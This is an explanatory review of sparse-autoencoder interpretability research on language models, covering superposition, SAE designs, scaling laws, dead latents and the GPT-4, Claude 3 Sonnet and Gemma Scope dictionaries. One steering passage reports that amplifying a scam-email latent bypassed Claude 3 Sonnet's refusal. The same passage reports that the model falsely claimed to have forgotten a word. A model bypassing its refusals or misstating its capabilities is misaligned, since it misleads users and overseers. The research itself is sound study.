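# Scaling interpretable representations in language models: large sparse autoencoders, weight-sparse models and automated description of features

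## What a feature dictionary is and what it costs to make

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose the architecture and the training text, but training sets the billions of weights that determine the network's behaviour, without any record of what each one does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network by splitting it into parts and working out what each part does. One way to get such parts is a feature dictionary, a long list of patterns that can occur in a model's internal state. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal wording.

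Researchers mostly build these dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained on the internal state of the model under study. The dictionaries have grown fast. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration from the AI company Anthropic, describes dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries for a one-layer model. A year later, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented more than 30 million entries across some 400 dictionaries, released for Google's Gemma 2 models. It is less clear whether this growth makes automated analysis of a model feasible or mainly shifts the work from producing entries to describing and checking them.

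### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list, called an activation, for every token. An activation with *d* numbers is also an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions, which is why researchers speak of "directions" in a model.

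Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Lieberum and colleagues point out that this makes the residual stream the bottleneck between early and late layers. Each block contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so a poor copy of an MLP's output does limited harm, but even a small error in a copy of the whole stream can damage the model's predictions.

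The obvious parts to study are the neurons, the individual numbers in an MLP's internal list. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model was processing from knowing that it fired.

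### Superposition

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) names superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally. The standard account, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), assumes that each feature has its own direction, so that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. An *n*-dimensional space has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. The resulting overlap causes interference, which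 means that when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions look faintly present too.

Interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

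These experiments establish that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far the results carry over to real language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Because of this calculation and failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons by forcing their activations to be sparse, the group decided to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations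 after training.

### The basic sparse autoencoder

If a model packs many sparse features into a short activation, the task is to get the long, mostly empty list of features back out. An SAE does this in two steps. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation **x** into a longer list **f**, and the decoder turns **f** into a reconstruction **x̂**:

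$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{b}_{enc} + W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in **f** is a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that its latent contributes when active. The number of latents is the dictionary's width. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

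over billions of activations. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of all active latents, and the constant λ sets how heavily the training punishes them. Without this penalty an SAE could copy activations using many latents at once and separate nothing.

A toy example with three-number activations and six latents shows the arithmetic. The labels are invented. Every encoder bias is −0.2, the decoder bias is zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same directions. The activation is **x** = (3.0, 0.1, −2.0).

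| Latent | Label | Direction | Match with **x** | Value after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | computer code | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | person's name | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | date | (0, −1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | question | (0, 0, 1) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 6 | legal wording | (0, 0, −1) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Two of the six latents are active. The decoder adds 2.8 times the French direction to 1.8 times the legal direction, which gives (2.8, 0, −1.8). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09, and the penalty is λ times 4.6. An analyst could read the activation as "French, legal".

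In the same example, the bias that removed the faint match with "person's name" also lowered both correct latents by 0.2. Later designs reduce this shrinkage by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating their strength. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents, and JumpReLU SAEs apply a learned threshold to each. The packing itself causes a second problem. A French text full of code would push the first number up and down by equal amounts, so no encoder could distinguish it from a text with neither French nor code.

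Stronger algorithms exist for this kind of recovery. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features the model itself cannot access. An SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

None of this guarantees that a latent matches a feature, so Lieberum and colleagues distinguish between the two terms. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is made up of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

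### Measures of quality

Two of the four numbers that recur in the literature are L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 2 in the toy case. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the toy case were zero, the explained variance would be 1 − 0.09/13.01, or 0.993.

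Explained variance treats all errors alike, whether or not the model depends on the missing part. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token, which is called the loss increase, or delta loss. Some papers instead report the share of loss "recovered" relative to deleting the activation. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue against this because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison. The loss can also improve with little change in explained variance, as it generally did when He and colleagues let more latents fire per token in their dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

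Dead latents are dictionary entries that never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and up to 90% of their latents died when they took no steps to prevent it. The number of useful entries can therefore be much smaller than the dictionary's nominal width.

A dictionary could score well on all four and still not be meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having an entry for each, but would reveal no structure.

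### Splitting, absorption and circuits

Widening a dictionary adds new entries and can also replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, they found three. One preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction they had not known the model made. Splitting is often harmless, since a narrow dictionary serves as a summary of a wide one, but it means the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

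Feature absorption is more troublesome, because a general latent stops firing where a more specific one has taken over its role. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a component of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it.

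The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, merging the two doesn't make reconstruction worse, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, at higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. They count splits and absorptions by comparing latents with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows their procedure.

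Absorption also complicates the search for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected model parts that are claimed to carry out one behaviour. *Talking Heads* traces how two language models suppress certain items in a list. Some layers write a signal into a small part of the residual stream, and later layers read it out. The parts of a circuit can be latents, including those of transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of its state. If "starts with S" is represented partly by its own latent and partly by hundreds of word latents, a circuit for spelling needs far more parts than its description suggests. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the model's computation, not just its output.

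### Where the money goes

Making a usable dictionary costs money at five stages: running the model to collect activations, storing them, training the dictionary, describing its latents, and checking the descriptions.

Activations are collected by running the model on text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those of about a million. The activations take up far more space than the text. For one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 8 billion tokens filled about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days still typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them. Regenerating them is the better choice for a team that lacks fast disks or knows its training settings in advance.

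Training a single dictionary takes fairly little computation. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 activations per batch, training on 8 billion activations takes about a day. A full suite takes far more because each layer and each location within it needs its own dictionary, usually at several levels of sparsity. Counting these variants, *Gemma Scope* comprises over 2,000 SAEs, and the whole project used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Two years later, He and colleagues still call a full suite highly resource-intensive, and for the largest of their three models they released dictionaries for only some of the layers.

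At this point the latents have numbers but no descriptions. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the most direct way to describe a latent is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and summarise what they share. A language model can write the summary, but a dictionary of 30 million latents needs one for each.

Checking a description is harder, because it can fit every example shown and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" fits those cases and scores highly, although the latent does not fire on most uses of the word. Catching the error requires testing texts on which the latent should not fire, which Gao and colleagues found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. They expect such errors to get worse as wider dictionaries produce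 rarer and more specific latents. Absorption causes the opposite error, in which a latent does not fire where it should according to its description, and the latent's strongest examples do not reveal the failure.

Bricken and colleagues checked a few latents thoroughly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fired. They could measure this because a program can recognise Arabic characters, and they chose latents that were this easy to test. They concede that most other latents, such as one for texts about fantasy games, have no comparably simple test.

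A method may reduce the resources needed for one stage without affecting the others. Storing activations saves a laboratory from running the model again, but it must still train every dictionary. Faster training doesn't reduce the work of describing each latent. The resources needed for collection and storage depend on how many tokens and layers a project covers, whereas those needed for describing and checking grow with the number of latents. Faster training can therefore even increase the total resources needed, because laboratories usually use the savings to train wider dictionaries.

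## Dictionaries with millions of entries: GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, most SAE research used models far smaller than commercial ones, and it was unclear whether the method would work at commercial scale. Two projects then showed that it did. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described one for the company's GPT-4. Each project covered a single layer, whereas later open libraries such as Gemma Scope 2 cover every layer. Both models are old now, but the two papers also measured the benefits and drawbacks of a wider dictionary.

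### TopK and dead latents

Researchers have to tune the basic SAE's sparsity penalty by trial and error, and it shrinks every active latent. Gao and colleagues dropped it in favour of the TopK rule, under which the encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{pre})\big)$$

Here **b**_pre is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. Since *k* fixes the number of active latents, the training loss is just the squared reconstruction error. In the toy example from the previous section, TopK with *k* = 2 would keep "French text" at 3.0 and "legal wording" at 2.0. The squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, because TopK doesn't shrink the two correct values.

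At equal L0, TopK dictionaries reconstructed activations better than dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, and the gap grew with width. However, TopK assigns exactly *k* latents to every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues think this is probably not optimal and would rather fix only the average number of latents per token.

TopK alone does not prevent dead latents. Training adjusts a latent through its effect on the reconstruction, and a latent whose value is always zero has no effect, so it tends to stay at zero. In the first part of OpenAI's two-part remedy, Gao and colleagues initialise each latent with parallel encoder and decoder directions, so that it initially writes back the same pattern it detects. Training can then move the two directions apart.

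The other part is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a job. During training, the program flags every dead latent. It then takes the error that the live latents have left over, **e** = **x** − **x̂**, and uses the flagged latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, to build a reconstruction **ê** of that error. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

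with α typically set to 1/32. The extra term pushes dead latents towards whatever the live ones are missing, and it adds only about 10% to the computation. With both measures in place, 7% of the latents in OpenAI's largest dictionary were dead at the end of training.

### How error falls with width and sparsity

A laboratory that can train wide dictionaries reliably still has to decide how wide to make them. Gao and colleagues trained many TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 activations until they stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results:

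$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

*L* is the error, measured as 1 minus the explained variance, *n* is the width, and *k* is the number of active latents. The fitted constants are α = −0.50 (unrelated to the weight of the auxiliary loss), β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

For a fixed *k*, the formula is simpler than it looks. The left-hand term is a constant times *n* raised to the power β_n + γ ln *k*. With 32 active latents that power is about −0.16, so doubling the width removes about 11% of this part of the error. With 128 active latents it is about −0.22, and doubling the width removes about 14%. The right-hand term does not contain *n* at all. It is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide dictionary, and it falls only slowly as *k* rises. Putting numbers into the formula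 gives these errors:

| Width | Error with 32 active latents | Error with 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| no limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

For a dictionary with a million latents and 32 active, making it sixteen times as wide lowers the error to 0.30, while activating four times as many latents lowers it to 0.28. Activating more latents is therefore the more efficient way to improve reconstruction, but an analyst then has four times as many entries to read for each token. The formula also stops holding when *k* approaches the length of the activation, because reconstruction is then trivial.

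The bottom row of the table depends on extrapolation. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a limit, but added the term because it made the fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case plain noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly capture. They also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same *k*, and gain less from each increase in width.

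OpenAI's largest run trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. The dictionary was so large that the team had to split it 512 ways across its hardware. They also wrote routines that skip multiplications by zero, which in theory makes training up to six times as efficient. Training the dictionary until it stopped improving would still have taken too much compute, so it is not one of the points used to fit the formula.

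The GPT-4 autoencoder has some latents for technical ideas, such as algebraic rings, and some that fire on the same concept in several languages. But when Gao and colleagues looked at random activations and not just the strongest, they found that a large fraction still had no single clear meaning. They hope that better training and greater scale will fix this, and tests on the much smaller GPT-2 give some support. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative sentiment, and checked how well the best single latent could do each one. Wider dictionaries generally did better. The test is easy to run, but it assumes that researchers can guess which features a model ought to have.

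### Anthropic's three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues kept the older design, which uses ReLU and penalizes the strength of active latents. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three dictionaries of different widths. All three had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

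| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. It has fewer live latents than OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary, which is half as wide. The two projects differ in model, layer and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of OpenAI's remedies for dead latents. The count of dead latents can also include working latents. Anthropic, like OpenAI, counts a latent as dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens, so a latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.

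Anthropic used scaling laws to decide how to allocate compute when training its SAEs. With other settings held constant, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs with different combinations of the two and found which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. As compute increased, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run. For the larger runs, they also extrapolated the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, and tried a few values near the prediction.

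The two teams disagree about whether to aim for the lowest loss for a given budget. That target makes sense for a language model, which is trained for its predictions. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained for its latents, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower loss simply because it has more entries to choose from. Templeton and colleagues found that low values of their own loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but they have little confidence that it is the best measure.

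### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

A latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge might not affect what the model does next. Templeton and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing latents while the model runs. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed one latent in the reconstruction at a chosen value, added the error back and let the model continue.

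Setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest natural value made the model describe itself as the bridge. Another latent is active on names of functions that add numbers. The team gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for the output. The model answered 2 without steering, but with the addition latent set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Setting a latent for code errors high made the model produce an error message for correct code, while setting it strongly negative made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

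Some of the steered behaviours are relevant to safety. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but wrote one when the team set a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum. In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget. When the team raised a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it.

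These results are good evidence that the latents' directions influence the model as their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because activations several times above the natural maximum never occur on their own. A smaller experiment is more useful for that question because its latents started at their natural strength. The team had the model complete a sentence about how John feels after he says he wants to be alone, and set each active latent to zero in turn. The two latents that mattered most for choosing "sad" over "happy" were one for the wish to be alone and one for sadness.

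Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well descriptions of latents matched the text that activated them. For four latents with simple meanings, strong activations nearly always fitted the description and weak ones fitted less well. Randomly sampled latents scored clearly higher than Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons. The team found it harder to measure whether a latent fires on *all* the text that matches its description, and mostly left that to later work.

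"Scaling Monosemanticity" argues that a dictionary only has to be trained once, after which finding a latent for a particular purpose usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. This is a fair point about looking up individual latents, but it does not help someone who wants to know everything a dictionary contains. The paper lists the number of features as an unsolved problem.

### Which concepts get their own latent

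Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To learn what determines whether a concept has a latent, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in its name and collected the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about the concept.

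Whether a concept had a latent was closely tied to how often it occurs in text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, but rarely mentioned elements did not. The team estimated frequency by counting how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in a sample similar to the training data. This method overcounts elements such as lead, because the word "lead" usually doesn't refer to the metal.

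The chance that a dictionary has a latent for a concept rises with the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve, and wider dictionaries reach the same chance at lower frequencies. When the team multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. A concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency is slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

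In the narrowest dictionary, which has about 1 million live latents, a chemical element has an even chance of having a latent if its name appears a little under 1,000 times per billion tokens. This even-chance point drops to a little under 370 in the middle dictionary, with 2.7 million live latents, and a little over 80 in the widest, with 12 million. An element named 100 times per billion tokens is therefore most likely missing from the narrowest dictionary and probably missing from the middle one, but more likely than not has a latent in the widest. If all 34 million latents in the widest dictionary had been alive, the same rule would put the even-chance point near 30, so dead latents reduce coverage of rare concepts in particular.

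The rule also implies that rare concepts require much more computation. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need about a billion live latents. They add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. In that case, a dictionary for concepts ten times as rare would need about ten times as many latents and ten times as much data, and so about a hundred times as much computation. OpenAI measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed until training stopped improving grew as the width to the power 0.65. At that rate, a tenfold increase in width takes about 45 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to fail eventually, because each latent would have hardly any examples to learn from. Later projects try to make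 better use of a limited amount of stored data.

A concept without its own latent can still appear in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. An analyst who searches only for a "New York City" latent would miss it. Some of the latents added in a larger dictionary subdivide concepts that a smaller one already covers. One San Francisco latent in the narrowest dictionary, for example, corresponds to eleven finer ones in the widest. But the two wider dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and the narrowest has nothing similar in that region.

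Templeton and colleagues think they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimate that finding them all in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The error that width does not remove

A dictionary may leave out something the model depends on, however many concepts it covers. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation at that one layer with the 16-million-latent reconstruction, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Yet the same dictionary scores 98.2% on the share of loss recovered, the measure the team argues against. Anthropic's steering experiments avoid this damage by adding the reconstruction error back in, so they don't show how well the model would run on latents alone.

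OpenAI's formula implies that part of the error would survive any increase in width. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what this leftover consists of, using public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. They looked for the matrix *B* that best predicts the SAE's error from the original activation. The predicted part, *B***x**, is the linear error, and what remains is the nonlinear error:

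$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} - B\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

The toy dictionary shows why the split is informative. If it had no latents for "question" and "legal wording", it would miss the third number of every activation. A matrix can copy that number from the activation, so this error is linear. If a latent exists but fires only when its feature is strong, the error grows with the feature up to the threshold and drops once the latent fires. No matrix can reproduce that pattern exactly.

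The linear part was surprisingly large, with a matrix able to predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Wider dictionaries had less total error, and a smaller share of it was predictable. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across widths at the same L0. It declined somewhat in other layers, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare. Wide and narrow dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens.

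Engels and colleagues infer that new latents mostly pick up features from the linear part of the error, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that still lack a latent. They tested this on one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, in which the two parts were of similar size, by training a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower when a language model used descriptions of them to predict where they fire. Both differences are consistent with the inference, but they are small and come from a single dictionary, so the two kinds of error may differ only in degree.

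The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

The error might come from a weak encoder, which has to pick the right latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with a slower search that builds up the best combination of the same number of latents for each activation. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Predicting the nonlinear error from dictionaries for earlier parts of the model worked better, although each dictionary accounted for only 4 to 14% of it. Some features may also form curved surfaces instead of single directions, a possibility that *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines.

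The nonlinear error fell when more latents could fire on each token. This agrees with OpenAI's formula, in which the limit for an infinitely wide dictionary also drops as *k* rises. If the pattern holds at greater widths, getting below that limit requires more active latents per token, which makes each activation harder to read.

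## Gemma Scope 2: dictionaries for every layer of a model family

A dictionary for a single layer, like those for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, shows what a model represents at that layer, but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. Google DeepMind's two *Gemma Scope* libraries cover whole open models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the newer library in *Gemma Scope 2*. It came out in December 2025 for Gemma 3, a family of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team wrote that it had given basic research on SAEs lower priority, but hoped the library would still be useful to others.

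### What the release covers

In every layer, the team trained SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Each of these three places has four SAEs, one for each combination of two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and two target values of L0 (about 10 and 100). Every layer also has eight transcoders, which brings the total for one layer of one model to 20 dictionaries and about 2.8 million latents. A second set for the model's chat version doubles both numbers. Many of these latents probably overlap, since the dictionaries describe the same few activations. At four depths in each model, the team trained further variants, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents.

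| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat models | three layers of the 9B model | a version of every dictionary |
| SAE widths | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Transcoders | 2B model only | every layer of every model |
| Dictionaries spanning several layers | none | crosscoders for all models, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
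| Data stored | about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | about 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | hundreds of billions | over 1 trillion |

The storage and parameter figures for the new library come from Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The maximum dictionary width has not changed since 2024, so the growth comes from covering more models, layers and dictionary types.

As in 2024, explained variance was similar at all three places, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased the model's loss the most. In the 1B model, wider dictionaries and those with a higher L0 reconstructed activations better, but neither width nor L0 significantly affected how interpretable the latents were. The team measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent and then use the description to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. Rarely firing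 latents scored slightly higher than frequently firing ones.

### Learned thresholds

Both libraries use the JumpReLU activation, which gives each latent its own threshold θ:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the toy dictionary from the first section, with the biases removed and every threshold at 0.5, JumpReLU gives the same result as TopK with *k* = 2. But if "person's name" had a value of 1.0 instead of 0.1, JumpReLU would keep it as a third active latent and TopK would discard it.

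The 2024 dictionaries were trained to minimise the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. This penalty ignores how strong a latent is, so it does not shrink the values. However, a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged and only occasionally switches a latent on or off, so the count provides no useful gradient for training the thresholds. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, an approximation that treats the jump as gradual within a narrow band around the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that too wide a band gives poorer reconstructions, while with too narrow a band the thresholds fail to train and the SAE does not become sparse.

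Gemma Scope 2 instead uses a penalty with an explicit target for L0, written L₀*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0 - L_0^*\right)^2$$

Here ‖**f**‖₀ is the number of latents active on a token. A second penalty applies to latents that fire very often, which formed a noticeable cluster in the 2024 dictionaries. By making this penalty strong, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

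### Nested dictionaries

To reduce absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, the team used Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order with several cut-off points, *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ. The first *m*₁ latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, as must the first *m*₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all these errors:

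$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_i} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

When only a few latents are available, general ones reduce the error most, so the early positions tend to hold general latents and the later positions more specific ones.

The earlier example of "starts with S" and "short", both present at strength 1, shows why this helps. Suppose the first cut-off comes after the "starts with S" latent and before the "short" latent. If both latents fire, the full dictionary makes no error and the first part misses only the "short" direction, for a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent absorbs the other one, the full dictionary still makes no error, but the first part has no active latent and misses both directions, for a squared error of 2. With a simple penalty of λ per active latent, absorption lowers the penalty by λ and raises the error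 by 1, so training discourages it when λ is below 1. This only works if a cut-off separates the two latents. Otherwise every part of the dictionary contains both or neither, and absorption adds no error.

Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the idea on artificial data in which specific "child" features occur only together with their general "parents". When a child was present, the parent's latent stopped firing in a standard SAE but not in the Matryoshka SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries also show much less absorption than other designs, though still some. McDougall and colleagues do not give absorption scores for the Gemma 3 dictionaries, but they show that early latents fire more often than late ones, as expected if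 the early ones are more general.

### From the base model to the chat model

Each Gemma 3 model comes in a base version, which continues text, and a chat version, which Google trained further to follow instructions. Experiments with the 2024 library suggested that the chat version did not need dictionaries trained from scratch. When Lieberum and colleagues used base-model dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the loss rose only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat version, though the gap in explained variance was larger. They guess that chat training mainly changes how strongly existing features are present, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

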